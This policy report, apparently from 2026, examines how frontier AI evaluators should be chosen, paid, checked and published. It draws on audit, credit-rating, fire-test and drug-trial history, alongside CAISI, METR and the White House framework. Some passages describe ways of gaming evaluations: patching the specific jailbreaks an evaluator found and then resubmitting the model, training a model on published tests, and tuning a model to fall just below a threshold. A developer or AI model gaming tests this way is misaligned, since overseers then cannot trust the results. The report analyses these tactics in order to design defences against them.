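There is little polling on the FAA itself. In AP-NORC polls, the share of Americans who consider air travel safe fell from 71% in early 2024 to 64% in February 2025, but the second poll came just after a collision over Washington killed 67 people, so the drop can't be attributed to the MAX. Passengers went back to flying on the MAX, though few travellers choose a flight by aircraft type.

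The behaviour of other regulators is better evidence. For decades they had largely accepted the FAA's certificates. In April 2019 the European Union's aviation regulator told the FAA that it would approve the MAX's design changes itself and carry out its own broader review. It cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023, although trade tensions may have contributed to the delay.

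This fits the working hypothesis that concealment damages trust more than error does. European officials could probably have forgiven a miscalculation about a sensor more easily than a system in which the FAA did not know what it had certified. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because 346 deaths and a late grounding would have damaged the FAA's standing even if Boeing had hidden nothing.

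### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required each polluting plant to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

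The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. Each of the 233 plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the back-checks.

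Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement came largely from their incentives rather than from differences between auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly through reductions at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

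The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The old system was also so corrupt that there was unusually large room for improvement. A technician can repeat a smoke measurement, but much of an AI evaluation is judgement about what the measurements imply. The back-checks should therefore carry over best to tests that a second team can rerun, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

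### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so for a time issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used that gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), which covers about 800 bonds issued in the 1970s. While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that would bring high fees or came from weaker borrowers, where S&P had the most to gain from generous ratings.

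Competition among rating agencies can make this worse, because issuers can shop around for a favorable rating. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch's market share rose, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit ratings became extremely generous for some complex products built from loans. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 of these products in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). They found that a leading rating agency had often given its top rating to a larger portion of a product than its own model supported, and that products with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. AI evaluators also combine test scores with judgement, and a client's influence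 would be hardest to detect in the judgement.

However, evaluators can get better access when the company pays them. Samuel Bonsall, who studied the same switch as Jiang and his co-authors, concluded in 2014 that issuer-paid ratings carried more information about borrowers' prospects, perhaps because companies shared more with an agency they were paying. A testing law can secure access without company payment by requiring developers to give evaluators what they need.

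In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain financial products, so that issuers could no longer choose their own rater. The final law reduced this to a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board. Legislators considering the same idea for AI should expect resistance from developers and from the evaluators that developers already hire.

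### Inspecting company auditors after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. At that time, oversight of American auditors consisted mainly of audit firms reviewing one another's work. Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. A levy on companies and brokers funds the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

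Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett tested whether this made company accounts more credible in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). Investors who believe a company's reported profits should react more strongly when those profits are surprising. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and financial year-end, so the researchers could compare companies already under it with similar ones that were not. Once the regime applied, share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported profits, and trading around annual reports also rose.

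Those investors may have been putting too much faith in the inspectors. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) partly addresses this concern. It studies foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors in countries that barred the American inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weak financial controls. Daniel Aobdia and Nemit Shroff found that inspected foreign auditors also gained 4% to 6% in market share after the board published its reports on them.

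Inspection has not made every audit reliable. The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, although it deliberately picks risky ones. Inspectors' later jobs have also undermined inspections. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired board staff who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG used the lists to revise its work in advance. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating on training exams. An AI evaluator that knew which of its tests a second team would repeat could likewise revise its work on those tests in advance.

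### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies in the September accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) will each hire their own auditor, according to Stan. Because the developer selects and pays the auditor, this is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditors might still do honest work, since they will be new, under close public attention and eager to build a reputation. But credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and they still issued unreliable ratings.

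*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make audits of frontier AI more trustworthy. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and the AI industry in either direction. The paper also calls for work on reducing auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that could revoke accreditation.

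Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the two highest levels. So no AI auditor hired this winter will be able to promise to catch a developer that behaves as Boeing's technical pilots did. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain from more auditing.

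Other groups are also writing standards. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is more cautious. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as something member companies use "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with them.

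The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) provides for licensed private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Licensing can keep out incompetent firms and lets the government revoke the licences of dishonest ones. It does little to reduce an auditor's incentive to please a developer to win the next contract if the developer can switch to another licensed firm.

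### CAISI and the White House

CAISI, which news reports now call CAISSI after a recent name change, takes no fees from the developers it tests. The doubts about its independence are political. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology director and the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). All these sources are anonymous, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's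 specific questions.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall took over and lasted three months. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no explanation and that the head of CAISI's parent institute would temporarily run the centre too. Axios's sources said that Fall had resigned. In an August letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), the congressman Ro Khanna said in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. The public has little chance of knowing whether a chief evaluator left freely if even a senior legislator can't tell.

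Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said the administration's order to stop publishing assessments was meant to last while officials carried out the president's June executive order. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", and Khanna asked why it had stopped. CAISI still released at least one assessment, a July report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, which Khanna's letter cites. A joint assessment may be harder to suppress, since the foreign partner can publish it too.

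A reasonable argument for moving CAISI closer to the president is that an evaluator protects no one if decision-makers ignore it. ABC News reports that some people expect the new arrangement to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute is also close to power, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. Developers still publicly credit the institute with finding flaws.

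Evaluators can brief the White House without letting it dictate their findings, but informal reporting lines make it hard to tell whether it is doing so. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that President Trump has already taken control of frontier model releases in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress. If the office that decides on a release also supervises the testers, then after a failure outsiders won't know whether the evaluators missed the danger or were told to keep quiet about it.

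### METR and the limits of refusing payment

METR, the non-profit evaluator, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Most of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The companies give it a good deal of free use of their models, which it discloses. METR would have to pay to replace this, but its evaluations need access to the models whether or not that access is free.

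Refusing payment removes one kind of pressure on evaluators, but others remain. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and was unusually open about these other pressures. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove their own confidential information from it, and any of them could have silently left the assessment partway through. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the organisation depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it resisted. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, which it stands by.

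Of the seven parts, METR does well on payment and much less well on access, because it works by invitation. A legal right to test would improve its access more than any amount of donated money. Donations can also stop, and a sceptic may suspect that donors who worry about AI catastrophes prefer alarming findings. No evidence suggests that METR has biased its results this way, but mandatory testing that relied on donations would invite the accusation.

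### Who should do the testing

Government evaluators can work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which private firms mostly can't. They also have no clients to lose. But they pay less than the industry they test, and a new minister or president can suddenly change their priorities. CAISI's regular allocation, not counting a loan, is only $10 million a year, according to ABC News.

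Commercial auditors could probably grow fastest, because they can pay high salaries and raise capital. But if clients choose them, they have the weakest incentives to deliver bad news. Non-profits such as METR have earned respect for their methods, but they are small. Evaluators of all kinds compete for the same few people. METR's Elizabeth Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments requires staff who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, so METR has to bid against the labs for them.

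Strict rules on past and future jobs would worsen this shortage, because many of the best evaluators have worked for a developer and some will want to again. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. A general rule would have worked better. It could have let him keep his job if he sold any financial stake and stayed out of decisions about Anthropic for a fixed time, and it would have applied to every developer regardless of the president's opinion of the company.

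In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, suggests using research centres that already work for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as an outside check. It notes that under the June executive order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for the most sensitive models and judges which ones meet it. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The Federation acknowledges that its proposal would take extra time and money. It would also leave the centres dependent on the Defense Department, which is eager to buy AI. They would provide a useful second opinion on classified tests, but an administration determined to get a particular answer could put pressure on their budgets.

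Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum. Pooling the money would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own test result. But if the Forum, an industry body, also chose which evaluators received the money, they would have to please the industry as a whole. A compulsory levy paid to a public body avoids this problem.

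### A recommended arrangement

The evidence supports a mixed system in which private and non-profit evaluators do most of the testing, while a government team handles classified work and repeats some of the other evaluators' tests. Developers would pay for the testing but would not choose who does it.

| Part | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The regulator draws an evaluator at random from licensed bodies with the right skills and no conflict of interest. | New evaluators need time to learn each company's systems. |
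| Payment | Developers pay a levy into a public fund, which pays fixed fees. Fees do not depend on the result or on meeting a deadline. | Fixed fees may be too low for an unusually difficult model. |
| Dismissal | Only the regulator can remove an evaluator during an assessment, and it must publish its reasons. | A slow or mediocre evaluator is harder to replace. |
| Access | The law lists the models, records and staff that evaluators may see. | More people hold secrets that spies and rivals want. |
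| Publication | The evaluator writes its own public summary. The developer can correct facts and request cuts for security, but cannot approve the conclusions. | Evaluators may write cautiously to avoid disputes. |
| Later jobs | Lead evaluators wait a year before joining a developer they assessed. Recruits from a developer stay out of its assessments for a year. | Some good people will refuse the work, and others will want higher pay. |
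| Checking | A separate team repeats a random sample of tests, and a body outside the regulator inspects its files. | Repeated tests use scarce staff and expensive computing. |

The checks need not be large. If 10% of an evaluator's results are wrong and another team repeats 30 tests chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong result is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. With ten tests, it is about 65%. An AI model's outputs vary from run to run, so the team would have to repeat each test enough times to tell an error from ordinary variation. It should also keep secret which tests it will repeat until the evaluator has filed its report.

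Someone outside the national government should do part of this checking, because a captured regulator might tolerate a captured evaluator. A partner institute abroad is a natural choice. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists ten members that already work together on methods, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Countries may refuse to share their most sensitive tests, so this would work better for tests of safeguards and behaviour than for tests related to weapons.

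Congress should also give CAISI a permanent legal basis, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish. The fixed term may be the least secure of these, because the Supreme Court struck down part of the PCAOB's protection against dismissal in 2010 and later rulings have gone further in the president's favour. Congress can more safely require written reasons when a director leaves and a public log of White House instructions about any assessment.

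We estimated earlier that eight review teams could handle 40 models a year with few delays. If each team has ten people at $600,000 a person, including overheads, the teams would cost roughly $48 million a year. Repeating a fifth of the work would add about $10 million. The total would be about $58 million, or nearly $1.5 million per model, excluding computing and secure offices. That total is almost six times CAISI's yearly allocation but less than the UK institute's budget.

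Qualified evaluators will be harder to find than the money to pay them. Random assignment achieves little if only three bodies can test a frontier model and one of them has a conflict of interest. In the first year or two, the regulator may have to let developers keep the auditors they hired under the accord. It could start the secret back-checks immediately, because these need only one extra team, and move to random assignment as more evaluators qualify. Nobody has yet tested these rules on AI, so the regulator could also introduce random assignment for some models before others and compare the results, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

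## Deciding what is published, and when

Even an honest, independent evaluator can find a danger that nobody outside the process hears about, so the law has to specify which assessment records become public, and when. After a failure, people will want to know what the evaluators found before release, and they will suspect officials hid any document that only comes out then.

### The records of an assessment

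Besides the short pass statement, an assessment can leave seven kinds of record.

| Record | Who needs it | What harm disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| The test plan, fixed before testing starts | Researchers and journalists checking whether the evaluator dropped a test | Developers could train a model on the exact tests, or it could learn to recognise them. |
| All results, including bad ones and abandoned tests | Hospitals, banks and others deciding how to use the model | Working attack methods would help criminals. |
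| The evaluator's reasoning | Other experts, and investigators after a failure | It may contain trade secrets or classified facts about weapons. |
| Dissent | Legislators and investigators | Managers or strangers might punish the dissenters. |
| Redactions: who removed what, and why | Anyone deciding how far to rely on the report | A precise description can give the secret away. |
| The developer's reply | Readers who want to hear the other side | It may describe security measures. |
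| Later corrections | Everyone who relied on the earlier version | Little, apart from embarrassment. |

Most of the danger lies in technical detail, such as the wording of a request that defeats a safeguard. A regulator can usually remove that detail and publish the rest.

AI companies and evaluators already publish some corrections. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests, and revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the revision "quiet". A correction should be as prominent as the original claim, because the people who most need it are no longer checking for updates.

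### Fire tests before Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, builders had covered the tower in combustible insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that manufacturers had kept poor fire-test results from their customers for years.

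Arconic made the panels. Builders could rivet them flat or fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes, which burned much worse. A 2008 certificate from the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, relied on a test of riveted panels but gave the impression of covering both forms. The builders at Grenfell used cassettes. According to the inquiry, Arconic deliberately concealed their danger from 2005 until after the fire.

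Celotex made most of the insulation. A wall containing it failed a large fire test in early 2014, then passed in May after Celotex added fire-resistant boards in critical positions. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, left the boards out of its report, and the inquiry found the organisation complicit. Another supplier, Kingspan, relied for years on a 2005 test, even though it had since changed how it made its foam and the newer foam had done very badly in tests.

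The government also had a warning from a large test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels with the same kind of core burned violently. Officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

Publishing these results might not have saved the tower, because the inquiry also found that the architect and contractors took little care over whether the materials were safe. But it would have given fire engineers, insurers and rival manufacturers elsewhere a chance to raise the alarm.

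England banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise flats in 2018, and a 2022 law created a regulator for tall residential buildings. The inquiry recommended that certificates include all the test results behind them and that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history. In February 2025 the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, nine of them only in principle, and began consulting on new rules for construction products. It refused to have the regulator issue certificates, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest.

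An AI developer could do what Celotex did, with a change less visible than an added board. It could submit a model, learn which requests got past the safeguards, block those requests and resubmit the model. The second result would be accurate but would reveal little about requests the evaluator hadn't tried. People need to see both results and a description of what changed between the tests.

### Drug trials that went unpublished

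Measuring how far selective publication distorts the evidence requires the complete set of results. The FDA has one for new drugs, because companies must send it their trials when they apply for approval. Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues looked up 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's records and searched the medical journals for each one (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

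| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but in the FDA's files the share was 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. Each drug still beat a placebo in the full data, so the benefit was real but exaggerated. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had withheld trials and how often journals had rejected them.

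The main remedy for unreported clinical trials is to register trials in advance. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law requires companies and universities to register many trials and to post the results, generally within a year of finishing. Anyone who checks the register can then see which trials are missing results.

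Reporting has improved since, though other changes in the industry may have contributed. When Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, nearly half of the trials without a positive result had been openly reported as such, and journals exaggerated the benefit about half as much as before. Enforcement has been weak. The FDA had not fined anyone when Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials and found that 41% had reported results on time and 64% had reported them at all.

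An AI evaluator could file its test plan with the regulator before it receives the model. It would later have to record whether it completed, changed or abandoned each planned test, and why. The plan could cover a core set of tests, and the evaluator could keep a log of everything else it tries. Testers often improvise the best attempts to get past a safeguard, and a rigid plan would make those attempts worse.

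### Washington's secrecy in 2026

The United States moved the other way in June 2026, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, links the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

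The president's June order also moved part of the work to agencies that are used to secrecy. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury and two security agencies must create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

The White House also kept its August testing framework from the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Some details reached the press after large technology companies met officials on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one of them, a plan to exempt lower-cost open models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost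 ‘open’ models*.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and the groups argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest labs. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question affects safety directly because the UK institute tests American models before release.

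If a model that went through this review caused serious harm, officials could not point to a public standard they had followed. They might have reviewed it carefully, but sceptics would have no reason to believe that.

### The case for secrecy and its critics

Some secrecy makes the tests better. An AI developer could train a model on published test questions, much as Volkswagen wrote software to detect a published emissions test. A developer that knows the exact threshold for a review might also design a model to fall just below it. And publishing records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would show others how to repeat them.

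These arguments justify hiding test questions and attack methods, and perhaps some thresholds, but not whether a test took place, what kind of danger it covered or what the regulator decided. Attackers seldom learn much from a general finding that they could not learn from the developer. For example, OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

Publication also has security benefits. Budd's letter points out that CAISI's reports on flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products. CAISI's July report on another Chinese model suggests that officials can separate harmless findings from dangerous ones when they want to. But if CAISI publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models and not those of American ones, the public record will be as lopsided as the antidepressant literature.

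### What a redacted report can show

Developers want secrecy for commercial reasons too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It was not a pre-release test, but a mandate would produce similar reports. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

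According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rose at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

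Readers can therefore learn that evaluators with unusually good access reached a striking conclusion but were quite unsure of the exact figure. The benchmark scores are consistent with that conclusion, but also with almost no acceleration. Readers can't see why most of the team settled on two and have to trust its judgment, though METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and readers would need it to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

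Redactions matter less when a report criticizes the company that made them, because the company evidently left the criticism in. A reassuring report with similar redactions deserves more suspicion, since the company may have removed criticism from it.

A company can also mislead readers by sounding more certain in public than in private, even if it redacts nothing. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's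 early warning threshold. The company's extra doubt does not seem to have needed protection as a trade secret. A mandate should require the public and confidential versions of a report to express the same degree of confidence.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason against publication but not against confidential disclosure to Parliament, and asked for a private copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). His distinction seems right, and a testing law could set the terms of confidential access in advance so that legislators don't have to negotiate for each report.

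### Redaction statements

In a redaction statement, an evaluator discloses whether a company removed anything from the report and whether the conclusions depend on what was removed. METR had the right to publish one with its assessment of Anthropic, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed in a public comment what had been cut from the report. The cuts included details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and he wrote that none affected the conclusions.

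An evaluator can also judge whether redactions are justified. METR (2025) read the full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage work, and considered the redactions justified on balance.

These statements are only a partial remedy because they cover redactions but not material that was never in the report. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on. Yet the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. METR was still free to criticise the report, and METR (2026) had found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

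Companies can influence the wording as well. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't tell which sentences changed.

The law could close some of these gaps by requiring a statement that gives each redaction's general subject, who requested it, the reason for it and its effect on the conclusions. The statement would also list the kinds of evidence that the evaluator relied on but left out, and include any sentence that the developer asked the evaluator to change.

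### A tiered scheme

Different readers need different amounts of detail, so a mandate can release the same file in stages.

| Who sees it | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The pass statement, the kinds of test and their outcomes, dissent, the redaction statement and the developer's reply | Before the model's release |
| Cleared reviewers from outside the regulator | The whole test file | On the day of the decision |
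| Members and senior staff of one legislative committee | The whole test file, in a secure reading room | On request, from the day of the decision |
| The public, after a failure | The whole test file, except passages that an independent official finds dangerous | Within 30 days |

The 30 days should start when the regulator, a court or an independent investigator finds credible evidence that a model that passed testing contributed to serious harm. If only the regulator could start them, it could delay publication by declining to call the event a failure.

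People also need to know that nobody edited the file after the harm occurred. When the regulator decides on a model, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that a standard program calculates from its contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. If each section had its own hash, outsiders could check the published sections while others stayed secret. A very short section needs random characters added before hashing, because someone could otherwise guess its contents and check the guess against the hash.

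Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, according to METR's *Updates*, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Legislators might leak for political advantage, which is a reason to let them read the file but not copy it.

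According to an automated summary by Pulse Augur, METR suggested a form of tiered disclosure in 2025, in which companies could share sensitive details with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It also recognised that disclosure might discourage developers from looking for risks. A mandate reduces this problem because the law decides which tests take place. If reports are released automatically, evaluators may write blandly and give their frank opinions only by phone. Requiring written reasons for each decision would help, but some of this will happen under any rule.

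### A file that would help attackers

Suppose criminals use Model Q, the invented model in the specimen pass statement, to shut down several hospitals' computers. The test file contains transcripts in which the model, with its safeguards off, broke into a practice network much like a hospital's. It also describes two ways of getting past the safeguards against biological weapons. Publishing the whole file within 30 days could help other criminals copy the attack before hospitals repair their systems.

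The independent official would withhold the transcripts and the two methods and release the rest. The public would still learn what the evaluators knew, and nothing released would teach anyone to attack a hospital. The file might show that the evaluators saw the model break into the practice network on 20 January, that they then made 1,000 attempts with the safeguards on, and that none of those attempts resembled the method the criminals later used. Or it might show that the evaluators planned to test that method but abandoned the test for lack of time. Either account would matter a great deal to the victims.

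Withheld passages should have release dates. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish, and the same period could apply to the transcripts, with an extension if hospitals were still exposed. The biological methods could be an exception and stay secret indefinitely, with a yearly review, because a method that works on one model may work on others, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

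The scheme works less well when even a general description is dangerous. Evaluators might find a simple trick that defeats the safeguards of every major model, and naming the type of trick could be enough for attackers to find it. The public would then learn only that the regulator had withheld something, and would have to rely on the cleared reviewers and the committee to object if the reason was bad. A government that wanted to hide a blunder could claim that every awkward finding was too dangerous to describe. The official who rules on such claims should therefore be a judge or someone else the government can't easily dismiss, and the regulator should publish the number of withheld passages and each one's review date.

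## Deciding who pays when a tested model does harm

The hospitals in that example would want money as well as documents. Patients may have died, repairs would be expensive, and the criminals are unlikely to pay for any of it. A court would have to decide whether the developer owes compensation even though Model Q passed its tests, and perhaps whether the evaluator does too. Legislators can settle much of this in advance. Their choice affects how careful developers are and how people react to a failure. If victims lose in court because the model passed, they may conclude that the tests existed to protect the company.

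### Fault, strict liability and the compliance defence

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm done by its defective product however careful it was. A compliance defence protects a company from lawsuits, wholly or partly, if it met the regulator's requirements. The strongest version ends the case, while a weaker one makes the court presume that the product was acceptable unless the victim proves otherwise.

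Two children who caught polio from Cutter's vaccine sued the company. The jury found that Cutter had not been negligent, but it awarded the children $139,000 and their parents $8,300 because a company that sells a vaccine implicitly promises that the vaccine is fit for use. On appeal, Cutter argued that such a rule would slow the development of new medicines. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal replied that this argument might have merit if a vaccine had merely failed to prevent a disease, but had little weight when the vaccine caused the disease. The California Court of Appeal explained that by 1969 strict liability had replaced the implied promise in such cases.

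A killed vaccine that contains live virus is plainly defective. Defects in an AI model are harder to define, because the skill that helps an attacker find flaws in software also helps a security team find them. Strict liability for AI therefore needs a definition of a defect, and the test file could supply part of it. For instance, if a model's safeguards work less well than the developer told the evaluators, a court could treat the model as defective without asking how carefully the developer built it.

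### Approved devices and approved drugs

American law treats approved medical devices and approved drugs very differently. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The label advised against using it in arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

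The FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest procedure, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval barred the claims. A 1976 law forbids states to add their own safety requirements for devices, and the court counted a jury's verdict as such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited from the design are not in court.

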